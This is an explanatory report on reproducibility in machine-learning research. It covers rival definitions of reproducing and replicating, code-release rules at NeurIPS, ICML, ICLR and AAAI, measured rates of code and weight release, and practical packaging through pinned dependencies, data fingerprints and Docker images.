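# Publishing code, models and deterministic training so that machine-learning experiments can be reproduced

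## What it means to reproduce a machine-learning experiment

Reproducibility in machine learning is the degree to which other people can obtain a research team's results again from what the team has published. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn a task from examples. Most research in it is experimental. A team trains a program in a new way, measures how well it performs and reports the number. Other people often get a different number from the same files, even though everything happens inside a computer. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, chose 30 highly cited studies, found 22 of them feasible to attempt, and reproduced 11 at least in part.

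Conferences and journals now ask authors to release the code behind their papers, and sometimes the trained model too. Some researchers go further and make training deterministic, so that a second run on the same setup produces a bit-for-bit identical model. How much these practices help depends on what "reproduce" means, and researchers disagree about that.

### A small experiment

Suppose a team has invented a new way to train image classifiers, programs that assign each photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. For its data, the team collects 60,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, each with its correct label. It sets aside 10,000 as a test set and trains on the rest.

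The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on several million numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. The training program feeds the network a small batch of photographs, compares its predictions with the labels, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with each batch, for many passes through the data. The code is everything the team wrote to do this, including the parts that crop and flip the photographs beforehand and compute the score at the end. The code runs on an operating system, numerical libraries and a graphics processor (GPU) that the team did not make.

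The team must choose some settings, called hyperparameters, before training begins. One is the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights. The team leaves other choices to chance, including the starting weights, the order of the photographs and which ones to flip. The computer makes these choices with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights (and usually of the training procedure's internal state), so that the team does not lose the whole run in a crash. The trained model consists of the final weights and the code of the network.

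The team then runs the model on the 10,000 photographs that were not used in training. It labels 9,400 correctly, a test score of 94.0%. That score means little without a comparison, so the team also trains a baseline, the existing method that the new one is supposed to improve on. The baseline scores 93.0%. The team concludes that its method is better solely because it labeled 100 more photographs correctly.

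Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, also takes an image classifier as his example and divides the end of such an experiment into outcome, analysis and interpretation. The outcome is the set of labels that the classifier assigns, the analysis is the error rates that the team computes from them, and the interpretation is the conclusion. Two runs can easily differ in one of these respects and agree in another. With a different seed, for example, the classifier might mislabel a somewhat different set of photographs and score 93.9%, which would change the outcome but not the conclusion.

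### Four verbs and their rival definitions

Repeating an experiment means running the same code on the same data and setup again and getting the same output. Reproducing it means that another team obtains the reported result on the same data, using either the authors' code or its own. If the second team writes its own code from the paper, the reproduction is called a reimplementation. Replicating an experiment means testing the same claim again with new data, models or experimental design. For example, the authors repeat the classifier experiment when they run their code twice and get 94.0% both times. A second team reproduces it by getting that score from the same 60,000 photographs, and replicates it by photographing new objects and finding that the new method still beats the baseline.

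This report uses the words in these senses, but much of the literature uses them differently. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that puts badges on papers whose results somebody has checked, even swapped its own definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in May 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as "reproduced" when an independent group obtains it with the authors' own materials, and as "replicated" when the group develops its materials independently. ACM did not change the original documents, so the same word can have either meaning on a badge, and readers have to check the version number.

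The organisers of the 2019 reproducibility programme at NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, chose another scheme, described in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020). It sorts studies by whether the data and the analysis stay the same, and a reimplementation tests whether the work is "robust". *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) starts from ACM's terms and classes reimplementation as "replicability". *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) calls it "independent reproducibility".

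| Source | Another team runs the authors' code on the same data (reproduce) | Another team writes its own code for the same data (reproduce, by reimplementation) | Another team uses new data (replicate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, since 2020 | reproduced | replicated | replicated, if the code is new too |
| Pineau and colleagues | reproducible | robust | replicable, or generalisable if the code is new too |
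| Raff and colleagues | reproducibility | replicability | replicability, or adaptability with the original code |
| Desai and colleagues | dependent reproducibility | independent reproducibility | direct replicability |

Only "repeatability", the same people doing the same thing again, has a fairly settled meaning. The confusion over terms persists. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) invites work on "reproducibility, replicability, and generalizability" without defining them. Desai and colleagues cite a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart.

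Some of these differences are only in labelling, and a reader can use the table to translate between them, but at least two are real disagreements. One is whether a reproduction has to use the original code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), an American consensus report, requires the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, find this too strict, because a team that writes different code can still carry out essentially the same experiment and confirm its findings. They prefer Gundersen's definition, under which independent investigators reproduce an experiment if they reach the same conclusions by following whatever documentation the original researchers shared. This definition is broad enough to cover every column of the table. Its weakness is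 that both an exact rerun and a loose reconstruction count as reproductions, so readers have to check each time which one was done.

The other disagreement is over whether rerunning the authors' code on their data is enough. For Raff and colleagues, a different team that gets the same results this way has reproduced them. Desai and colleagues say that unless the team also checks that the code does what the paper describes, it has achieved only "external repeatability", which adds almost nothing to what the authors' own second run had shown. They have a point about the evidence, but it seems simpler to call the rerun a reproduction and then report how closely the team checked the code.

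Researchers now also use the word "reproducibility" for much more than repeating an experiment. Raff and colleagues sorted 101 papers that described themselves as being about repeatability, reproducibility or replicability, and judged that a little under half were mainly about one of the three. The largest group, 19.8%, dealt with how to decide which of two models is better, which is the question the classifier team is trying to answer with its 100 photographs.

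### Reproducing methods, results and inferences

Another way to avoid this confusion is to keep one word and say what it applies to. In *What does research reproducibility mean?*, Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016) distinguish the reproducibility of methods, of results and of inferences. They found that the terminology was unsettled across all the sciences, and warned against using these terms as substitutes for "truth".

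Methods are reproducible if the authors have given enough detail and material for somebody else to carry out the same procedure on the same data. For the classifier, this means the photographs and how the team divided them, the code, the hyperparameters, the seed and the versions of the underlying software, for both the baseline and the new method. If the authors left out the learning rate, their methods are not reproducible, however good the classifier is. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) describes this level as reproducibility in principle, which depends on what the authors shared, whereas the other two levels concern what happens when somebody repeats the work. *Reproducible image handling and analysis*, a commentary on biological imaging, points out that this is also the only level a journal could feasibly check before publication.

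Results are reproducible if an independent study that follows the same procedure gets much the same numbers. Later authors differ on how independent the study has to be. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* describes matching the original procedures and data as closely as possible, while *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* describes applying the same methods to new data. On the stricter reading, which requires new data, a second team collects its own photographs of the same ten kinds of object and trains both classifiers from scratch. Suppose it gets 91.5% and 90.6%, both more than two points below the original scores. This doesn't necessarily mean the original team made a mistake, because the new photographs may be harder to classify. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* makes the general point that a new sample comes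 from a similar but possibly not identical population, and results can differ for reasons unrelated to flaws in the first study.

An inference is reproducible if other people reach the same conclusion, whether from a new study or from a reanalysis of the old one. In the example above, the inference is reproducible because the new method still leads by about a point. An inference can fail to reproduce even when the methods and numbers do. A second team might rerun the released code, get exactly 94.0% and 93.0%, and then notice that the authors tried fifty learning rates for their own method and one for the baseline. The team would then have no good reason to conclude that the new method is better.

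Gundersen's degrees of reproducibility (outcome, analysis and interpretation), which recent frameworks such as *PRIMAD-LID* (2026) still use, are similar to these levels but not identical. Gundersen distinguishes them by the stage of the experiment at which two runs agree. An experiment is "outcome reproducible" if the second classifier assigns the same labels as the first, and "analysis reproducible" if the labels differ but the same analysis of them leads to the same conclusion.

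### Where the demand for code came from

The idea that a paper should come with its code is older than modern machine learning. Jon Claerbout, a geophysicist at Stanford, worked on turning seismic recordings into images of the rock underground. He saw the software that made the image as the product of such research, since others could apply it to other data. In a project that began in 1990, his group published books on CD-ROM in which a reader could delete a figure and rebuild it from the raw data with the group's programs.

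Claerbout's Stanford colleagues Buckheit and Donoho (1995) brought his view to statistics in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*. They condensed it into the slogan that an article about computational science "is not the scholarship itself, it is merely advertising of the scholarship". For them, the scholarship was the complete software environment and the instructions that produced the figures. They compared publishing a computed result without its software to announcing a theorem without its proof.

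Buckheit and Donoho argued mostly from embarrassing stories, many of them about themselves. After an 18-hour day of adjusting figures, they had several hundred printouts and could not easily tell which ones matched the settings in the paper. In another story, which they say combines two true incidents, a researcher asked an author which parameters had produced a striking picture. The author admitted to having forgotten them and to having kept the paper vague for that reason. Buckheit and Donoho's remedy was WaveLab, a free package of more than 700 files with a separate folder of scripts for each of their group's articles. Claerbout had claimed that working this way took little extra effort. They thought he had grossly understated the effort, but held that the effort itself guarded against sloppiness and self-delusion.

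In *15 Years of Reproducible Research in Computational Harmonic Analysis*, Donoho, Maleki and colleagues (2008) were still critical of traditional publication, writing that it could not find and root out errors in scientific computing. Machine-learning researchers organised around the problem somewhat later. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) traces the field's reproducibility challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published papers and report the results, to a small experiment that Joelle Pineau started in 2018. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track in 2026.

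### Three purposes of a release

People who ask for code want it for different reasons, and no single package suits them all.

One reason to reproduce an experiment is to catch errors. Desai and colleagues describe a 2017 study that reported 91% accuracy in identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. The team had released its code and part of its data. When Verstynen and Kording examined them in 2023, they found leakage, meaning that information from the scans held back for testing had influenced the choice of features that the classifier used. The 91% was a large overestimate, and the discovery led to the paper's retraction. To let others catch such errors, a release must contain the code that actually produced the published number, especially the parts that prepare and divide the data. A version cleaned up afterwards may no longer contain the mistake. The weights alone would have been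 of little use, because leakage happens in the procedure and the finished model may not show any sign of it.

Another reason to reproduce an experiment is to build on it. Someone who wants to sort photographs of birds with the new method needs code that runs on other data, permission to reuse it, clear instructions and, if possible, the trained weights, so that they don't have to train the model from scratch. The seed and the script that drew the paper's figures hardly matter for this purpose.

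The remaining reason is to give evidence for the claim. Released code has a drawback here, because it can contain mistakes and whoever reruns it copies them. Pineau and colleagues list this among the objections they heard to asking for code at all. They agree that reimplementing a method from its description has significant value, but answer that the code is still a great help in checking a method or writing a new version of it. Buckheit and Donoho had already pointed out that when a student reports that an idea does not work, the fault may lie in the idea, the program, the parameters or how the student displayed the results, and a professor who cannot get into the student's software cannot tell which. A failed reimplementation leaves the second team in the same position. For the classifier, then, the team needs to publish a description full enough to reimplement from, the original code to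 consult when the two versions disagree, and the settings, logs and scores of every run, for the baseline as well as the new method, including runs left out of the paper.

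## Finding out what conferences require and what authors release

Whether a team publishes all of this depends partly on where it submits its paper. The leading general conferences in machine learning are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All three encourage authors to release code, but none requires it. About half of the papers they accepted in 2025 came with downloadable code.

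### The 2019 programme and what followed

Many current rules go back to the reproducibility programme that Pineau and colleagues ran at NeurIPS in 2019. The organisers encouraged, but did not require, code release with the final version of accepted papers. They required a checklist about methods, data and experiments with every submission. They also ran that year's reproducibility challenge, which covered only 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers, according to *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026).

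The share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code by the final version rose from less than half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019. It is hard to say how much of this rise the programme caused, because there was no comparison group and sharing code was already becoming more common. ICML reached 67% in the same year mostly by encouraging authors to release code, which suggests the checklist was not essential. Only about a third of the NeurIPS reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them judge a paper.

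The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) has since become more like a journal. NeurIPS explains the change by saying that the field values novelty, so researchers need some other reward for reproducing existing work. Since 2023 the reports have appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open reviews. MLRC is now an official NeurIPS track, but its papers do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. TMLR has to accept a study first, and the organisers then check that it fits the track. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which their authors are due to present in Sydney on 10 December. Four of them examine the same two original papers. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, so a given paper is very unlikely to get this kind of scrutiny.

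### What authors have to do in 2026

NeurIPS has made its checklist compulsory and rejects without review any paper that lacks it. Authors answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer in a sentence or two, and NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper. They must say whether the paper gives the hyperparameters and explains how they were chosen, whether it reports error bars and what variation these capture, and how much computing power each experiment needed. Under the guidelines, they should also estimate the total computing power and say whether the project used more than the paper reports, for example on failed experiments. There is no separate question about seeds.

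NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" to the question about open code and data, and doesn't reject a paper for this alone unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. It does require "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be detailed instructions, a checkpoint or access to a model that the authors host. The classifier team from the previous section could therefore describe its method thoroughly, keep its code and weights private, and still comply. If the team did release code, NeurIPS would ask for scripts for both the new method and the baseline, and a list of any experiments the scripts leave out.

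Nobody is specifically assigned to check these checklist answers. NeurIPS (2026), in its main-track handbook, invites reviewers to use the checklist and reminds them that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers don't have to open the supplementary files, which contain the code.

ICML and ICLR are less formal. ICML promises to take "easy availability of code" into account in its decisions, but lets reviewers decide whether to look at the supplementary files. Its review form gives "inadequate reproducibility" as an example of a reason to reject, but doesn't include instructions for establishing it. ICLR's rules for papers due in September 2026 require a statement about the use of AI but only recommend one about reproducibility. The reproducibility statement is a paragraph that points readers to the relevant details elsewhere in the paper and its files. ICLR encourages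 reviewers to look at those files but doesn't require it.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs another large conference, has its own *Reproducibility Checklist*. It covers randomness more directly than the NeurIPS checklist and has items on how authors set their seeds and how many runs each result is based on. NTNU's *How-to for AAAI Reproducibility Guidelines* explains that sharing code is optional. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to upload code for the reviewers, but AAAI leaves supplementary files out of its proceedings, so readers can get the code only if the authors also host it publicly.

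Journals have no annual deadline, so they have more time to check papers. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) also has a checklist, and Hicsonmez and colleagues describe three further measures: structured abstracts, badges for papers with open materials or an independent reproduction, and a track for reports that reimplement and validate an earlier JAIR paper. TMLR gives a "reproducibility certification" to suitable studies. For those that go on to the NeurIPS reproducibility track, NeurIPS strongly recommends releasing the code but does not require it, and wants authors to deposit it in Software Heritage, a permanent public archive.

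A few venues check the materials behind their papers. At MLSys, a smaller conference on the engineering of machine-learning systems, a separate committee examines these materials for accepted papers if the authors submit them, and decides whether they earn ACM's badges.

### How much code and how many weights authors release

Hicsonmez and colleagues counted what authors had released with 55,377 papers published between 2021 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two computer-vision conferences, CVPR and ICCV. A program extracted every web address from each paper, and a language model picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The program then tried to download the repository, and the model checked the files for training code, test code and weights. The researchers adjusted their instructions to the model until its answers matched a human's on 100 papers. They could not estimate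 the error on the rest, but think the model slightly overcounts.

The table gives the results as shares of the papers they could download. "Any code" means training code, test code or both.

| Conference (month held in 2025) | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 | Weights, 2024 | Weights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR (April) | 48% | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% | 22% | 23% |
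| CVPR (June) | 39% | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| ICML (July) | 31% | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% | 16% | 16% |
| ICCV (October; 2023 in place of 2024) | 42% | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| NeurIPS (December) | 38% | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% | 21% | 17% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences. Their counts show this decline for training code, but the share of papers with any code was flat at ICLR and rose by a fraction of a point at ICML. The 2025 NeurIPS figure for any code looks doubtful. At every other conference, nearly all repositories with training code also had test code, but the NeurIPS total implies that hundreds had only one of the two. If the overlap had been like ICLR's that year, the NeurIPS share would be about 42%, and the fall would be much steeper.

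Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the share of theoretical papers, which may have no code to release, was falling, so these papers don't explain the decline. Delays in posting code are harder to rule out. The team collected citation counts in January 2026, and if they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors at NeurIPS 2025 had had only a few weeks since the conference to post their code. The table is consistent with such delays, since the share of papers with training code fell by about 11 points at the two conferences held last and by 1 to 5 points at the other three. Counting the same papers again a year later would show whether delay explains the decline. Until then, it seems safest to say that code release has stopped growing and may have fallen.

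Far fewer papers come with model weights than with code. In 2025, about one in five papers at the five conferences came with weights, so for most papers, anyone who wants the trained model has to train it again.

Papers with public code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without. Hicsonmez and colleagues hope this will encourage authors to share their code, but note that it is only a correlation. Code probably attracts some citations, because people who build on it cite the paper. But a well-staffed laboratory is more likely both to publish an influential paper and to have someone free to tidy the code. Authors may also put more effort into releasing work they expect to be popular. Authors therefore can't use the comparison to predict how many citations they would gain by releasing their code.

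### Why estimates run from 20% to 87%

Other published estimates of how many papers share code differ widely from these. *Paper2Code*, a study of automatically generating code from papers, found public code for about 20% of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024. Hicsonmez and colleagues found it for about 50% of the same conferences' papers. They attribute the gap to *Paper2Code* searching only the abstracts, when most authors put the link later in the paper. AuditOwl, a system of AI agents that audits research code, produced an estimate of 87%.

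Much of this range can come from a single set of papers, depending on what counts as "availability". Of the 3,708 ICLR papers from 2025 in the count, 88% contained a link that the language model classified as the paper's code. Only 68% led to a repository that the program could download, because many links were dead or pointed to something else. Some repositories held little more than a short description, so only 53% of the papers had any training or test code. The share with training code was 47%, and the share with weights was 23%.

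This may also explain why release at NeurIPS seems to have fallen from nearly 75% in 2019 to 38% in 2021. Of the 2021 papers, 66% had an apparent code link, and the later checks removed almost half of those. Some of the links had probably worked when the papers came out. Counting soon after publication would include code that later disappears, but it would miss code released late.

Even the number of links can be misleading. The number of NeurIPS papers without a web address fell from 637 in 2021 to two in 2024, probably because NeurIPS now publishes its checklist with each paper, and the checklist contains several web addresses. The language model reported a code link in 96% of the NeurIPS papers from 2025, but the program could download a repository for only 57%.

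The share of papers with code also depends on which papers are counted. Hicsonmez and colleagues divide by all accepted papers, including purely theoretical ones. A study restricted to papers with experiments would find a higher share, even if it examined repositories in the same way. The most useful figure for a reader who wants to rerun an experiment would be the share of experimental papers with working training code. The closest figure in this count is the 39% of all papers that had training code in 2025, but nobody ran that code to see whether it worked.

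### Should release be a condition of acceptance?

Some conferences already require code. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention VLDB, a database conference, and ASIACCS, a security conference. ASIACCS makes exceptions for researchers with a valid reason not to submit code, and it did not evaluate the code it received in 2026.

The main argument for a general rule is that encouraging authors to release code seems to have achieved as much as it can. Reviewers sometimes give authors credit for promising to release code, but it is easy to find repositories that have displayed "code coming soon" for more than a year. A paper without code can also hurt other researchers, because if it reports a record score that nobody can reproduce, reviewers may reject later methods for failing to beat it.

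Companies object that their code is valuable to competitors, or that they can't release it for legal and security reasons. Conferences have generally accepted these objections. ICML allowed "the code is proprietary" as an answer in 2024, and IJCAI, another general AI conference, also recognises privacy and copyright as reasons for withholding materials. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that secrecy gains a company only a little time if its paper contains enough detail for others to reimplement the method, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't.

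Reimplementing a complicated method can take months, so a company might reasonably withhold its code to keep that lead. A paper about a closed model can also be worth having if other people can test the model through a hosted service, which NeurIPS allows. A strict rule requiring code release might lead companies to publish less. But when a company's paper claims that one training method beats another, outsiders usually can't check the claim without the training code, and it isn't obvious why reviewers should trust it as much as a claim they can check.

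Reviewers also complain that code written over months takes a long time to read, and that running it may need more GPUs than they have. It may also be unsafe to run, and NeurIPS advises its reviewers to run submitted code only in isolation from their own machines. These are good reasons not to make reviewers audit code, but weak reasons not to make authors release it, because the people who later want to use or check the code would do the work. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that somebody check, before the conference opens, that the link leads to real code, which a program could largely do. Judging by the ICLR figures, even that check would catch many of the failures.

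Chris Drummond, a longtime critic of the reproducibility movement, makes a more basic objection. As Hicsonmez and colleagues summarise his view, reproducibility is not essential to science, misconduct does little damage, and requiring code would reduce paper acceptance to narrow technical criteria. He is right that a paper can be valuable before anybody reruns it. But released code helps people find honest mistakes such as leakage, as well as misconduct, and finding those mistakes is a good enough reason to want it.

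Hicsonmez and colleagues would have reviewers check training logs and recompute the reported scores. They would not make code compulsory, because they doubt that any large venue would agree to it. A stronger rule that still seems workable would require authors to release their code by the final deadline or publish a specific reason for withholding it, with an automatic check of the link. NeurIPS already collects these reasons, so it would mainly need to treat a weak reason as grounds for refusal and check that the code exists. Companies with a real legal obstacle could still publish. The rule would do little about released code that does not run.

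## Packaging code and data so that a stranger can run them

Released code often depends on something that is on the authors' computer but not in the repository. For *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, Shulepov (2026) chose 39 research repositories and tried to run one test, example or experiment from each. Only 13 worked at first, and another 11 ran after repairs to the surrounding software, without edits to the code. The obstacles included libraries that no longer installed, functions that newer versions had removed, and undocumented requirements. Authors can prevent these problems much more easily than a stranger can repair them, because the authors still have a working setup.

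### What a repository should contain, and what most do contain

In 2020, Papers with Code, a website that matched machine-learning papers to their code and belonged to Facebook's AI laboratory, published an early attempt at a standard, the ML Code Completeness Checklist. NeurIPS made it part of its code submission process that year, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). The checklist has five items: a specification of dependencies (the libraries that the code needs), training code, evaluation code, trained models, and a README file, the page of instructions that visitors see first, with a table of results and the exact command for each.

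Papers with Code's *Tips for Publishing Research Code* (2020) supports the list with a sample of repositories from NeurIPS 2019. Those with all five items had a median of 196 GitHub stars and a mean of 2,664. The mean is so high partly because the sample includes very popular repositories such as PyTorch. As with the citation counts in the previous section, the link with popularity is only a correlation, so it is weak evidence that the checklist helps. The list also has no item for data, and a repository can satisfy all five items and still not run.

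Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, looked for standard files in the GitHub repositories linked from conference papers. Of 1,008 repositories from ICML 2024, 95% had a README, but only about half had a licence. Without a licence, GitHub's terms let visitors view the code and copy it within GitHub, but not otherwise use it. About 90% of the repositories used Python, yet only 39% had either of the two usual files for listing dependencies. Roughly a quarter were set up to be installed as a library, and few had automated tests. ICLR repositories did slightly better. NeurIPS repositories were the least likely to have a licence, although the conference asks for one in its guidelines.

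These numbers are rough because Wolter and Veeramacheneni examined the repositories as they stood in 2025, checked only for file names, and may have counted other people's libraries that a paper linked to. But Blum and Schenkel (2025), in *Computational Reproducibility*, searched more widely and got a similar result. Of 151,759 repositories belonging to computer-science papers, 46.6% had at least one file describing the software environment.

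Competition to publish first is a weak reason to leave out a licence or a package list, which take minutes to add. It is fairer to object to demands for a full test suite, because careful engineering slows researchers down, and tests of neural networks take a lot of compute and have variable outputs. Wolter and Veeramacheneni accept some of these objections and warn that a "mindless test crusade" could lead authors to withhold their code altogether.

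### Building the package

Packaging starts with version control. A program such as Git saves each version of the project as a commit with its own identifier, so the authors can name the exact commit that produced the published numbers. The repository needs the training code, the evaluation code and the scripts that prepared the data. Authors easily forget the preparation scripts because they may have run them only once, months before the deadline. Suppose the classifier team from the first section cropped its photographs with a short script on a student's laptop and never committed it. A stranger who runs the training code gets a "file not found" error. If the stranger then writes a new cropping script, the code runs, but the score might be 93.1% instead of 94.0%, with no error message to explain the difference.

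The next step is to pin every dependency, which means recording the exact version of each library. If a package list contains only the name `numpy`, the installer fetches the newest compatible version, whereas `numpy==1.26.4` always installs the same one. An update can break unpinned code or, less noticeably, change its results. For example, an image library might change its default method of shrinking photographs, and a classifier's score would shift without any error message. Blum and Schenkel describe a real case in numpy, the library that appeared most often in their sample. After its developers changed the order in which it added numbers, the dot product of two short vectors no longer exactly equalled the same sum written out by hand.

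Only 43% of the 82,225 lists that Blum and Schenkel found for pip, Python's usual installer, pinned every package. Authors left the numerical libraries numpy, scipy and pandas unpinned 30% of the time, but pinned certifi, a collection of web security certificates that nobody should want to freeze, 98.5% of the time. Probably few of them pinned certifi deliberately. The command `pip freeze` lists every installed package with its version, including packages that other packages brought in, while people who type a list by hand tend to name only the main libraries. The exported list is better to publish, but it doesn't fix the version of Python, so authors have to record that separately.

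Researchers also have to record the hardware and the GPU's driver, the program through which the operating system controls it. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for a description of the computing infrastructure, and a useful description gives the model, memory and number of GPUs, the driver version and the operating system. Without this, a stranger with a smaller GPU may run out of memory, halve the batch size to make the program fit, and unknowingly run a different experiment. A new GPU may not work with the old library.

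Unrecorded settings can change a result without causing an error. For example, a researcher might set a new learning rate on the command line and publish the better score, but leave the old value in the repository's script. A stranger who follows the instructions then gets a lower score. Authors can avoid this by keeping one file per experiment with every hyperparameter and the seed, and having the program read it at the start and save a copy beside the results. These files contain only the settings that gave the best score, so authors should also report the range of values they tried, which is an item on the same checklist.

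Researchers then fix which examples belong to the training set, the test set and the validation set (the one used to choose settings). Publishing the seed that shuffled the examples isn't quite enough, because a library update or a different file order on disk can change the shuffle. It is safer to save the list of examples in each set and publish a fingerprint of the data. The usual choice is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one pixel gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. A stranger can compute the fingerprint of the downloaded copy and compare it with the published one. A mismatch proves that the files differ, but not where or whether the difference matters. It helps to fingerprint both the raw and the prepared data, because if only the prepared data differ,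 the fault must lie in the preparation.

Last, each table and figure in the paper has its own command, and the README lists each command with the numbers it should produce. This makes it less likely that the results depend on an undocumented step after training, such as averaging scores in a spreadsheet.

### Testing it on a clean machine

Testing the package on the authors' own computer can hide problems, because everything the code needs is already there. A path such as `/home/maria/photos` works on Maria's computer and almost nowhere else. Blum and Schenkel found 1,696 pip lists that install something from the author's local disk. Wolter and Veeramacheneni recommend tools such as tox, which creates a fresh Python environment, installs the package in it and runs the tests. This catches a missing library, but not Maria's path if she runs the tests on her own computer. It is better to rent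 an empty machine and ask a colleague to set up and run the code there using only the README. If training takes days, the authors can add a short version that uses a few hundred photographs.

A run that finishes isn't necessarily the right run, though. Shulepov's main experiment tested whether the checks that already come with research code would notice a change to the experiment itself. It planted one fault in each repository, of one of four types:

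- increasing a seed by one;
- loosening an exact version pin, so that the installer could choose a newer version;
- switching off stratification, which keeps the categories in the same proportions in the training and test sets;
- adding a fold to cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into several parts (folds) and hold out a different one each time they train.

Of the 24 repositories that ran, one had a fault that made no difference because the installer chose the same version anyway. The existing checks caught 2 of the other 23 faults. Both were among the four loosened version pins, which can let in a newer library that crashes the program, and any check will detect a crash. The checks missed all eight changed seeds, all six missing stratifications and all five extra folds.

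The sample is too small to show that 91% of research code has useless checks, and 11 of the 23 checks were examples written to show people how to use the software. A good test of a library should arguably pass with any seed. The success criteria that Shulepov recorded in advance for 29 repositories are more telling. In 22 of them the program only had to finish, seven had explicit assertions, and none compared a result with a reference value or a numerical threshold. This is easy to fix. A script can compare the installed versions, the data fingerprints and the number of folds with the recorded values, stop if any of them differ, and check that the final score falls within a stated range.

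### Package lists, containers and machine images

A pinned list takes one command to make, but it covers only the packages that one installer manages. A container holds the program together with its libraries and system files, and uses only the kernel, the core of the operating system, from the computer it runs on. With Docker, the most common container tool, authors write a recipe called a Dockerfile, from which Docker builds an image, the file that people run.

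Sharing a Dockerfile is not equivalent to sharing the image built from it, although some scientific papers treat it that way. A typical Dockerfile installs whatever package versions are current, so the same file produces different images over time. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) took 5,298 builds that had succeeded in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later. Only 72% still worked. They could compare the packages in 1,096 of the new images with those in the originals. Only 70 of the 1,096 had the same version of every package, and in half of the 1,096, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

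In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) could build only 56% of 2,000 repositories that had Dockerfiles. Nobody had checked that these Dockerfiles ever worked, which probably lowered the rate. Building the same Dockerfile twice gave bit-for-bit identical images in 2.7% of the successful cases, and standardising the timestamps raised this to 21%. The remaining differences were often in logs and caches. Such differences matter when checking an image for tampering, but are unlikely to change a classifier's score.

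Authors can improve a Dockerfile by pinning its packages and its base image, the ready-made system on which it builds. The name `python:3.11` can refer to a different image next month, so Solarin's example adds the image's SHA-256 digest, which identifies exactly one image. But good practice explained little of the variation in Malka and colleagues' data, perhaps because so much else in the system keeps changing. They point to Nix and Guix, package managers for which there is much stronger evidence that they can rebuild the same environment. Both can also produce images that Docker can run, but using them means learning an unfamiliar tool.

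Saving the Docker image avoids having to rebuild it, as long as the image remains available. Of 3,620 images whose original address Malka and colleagues could find, 2,079 were no longer available. Authors should therefore archive the image with its Dockerfile, so that others can see what the image contains and modify it.

A full machine image copies the entire disk, including the operating-system kernel and the drivers that a container leaves out. It is the largest of these options and the hardest to share, and a stranger needs compatible hardware or a virtual machine that can use a GPU. Neither Docker study measured how long machine images last. An old driver won't operate a GPU released after it, so even a perfect copy of the disk can become useless. For most papers, a pinned list and an archived container image seem enough. A machine image is worth sharing mainly when the result depends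 on a particular driver or kernel.

### A worked example from 2026

In *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026) trained three small models to write Python programs. Their data came from a public collection of about 1.6 million synthetic code examples that has no version number. They kept the 129,063 Python examples, removed those too long for the models, and split the remaining 47,649 into training, validation and test sets. A build manifest, a file describing how they made the dataset, contains the seed and proportions of the split, the resulting counts, and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units for the model). They then computed a single SHA-256 fingerprint over the three sets and the manifest.

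| What the team recorded | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions of 129 packages | updates that break the code or change a default | packages that disappear from the internet |
| Python 3.10.14, PyTorch 2.6.0, CUDA 12.1 (NVIDIA's software for computing on GPUs) | mismatched versions of the main software | GPU operations that vary slightly between runs |
| One NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory | guesswork about the hardware needed | different behaviour on other GPUs |
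| Build manifest | uncertainty about how the team filtered and split the data | changes to the public collection |
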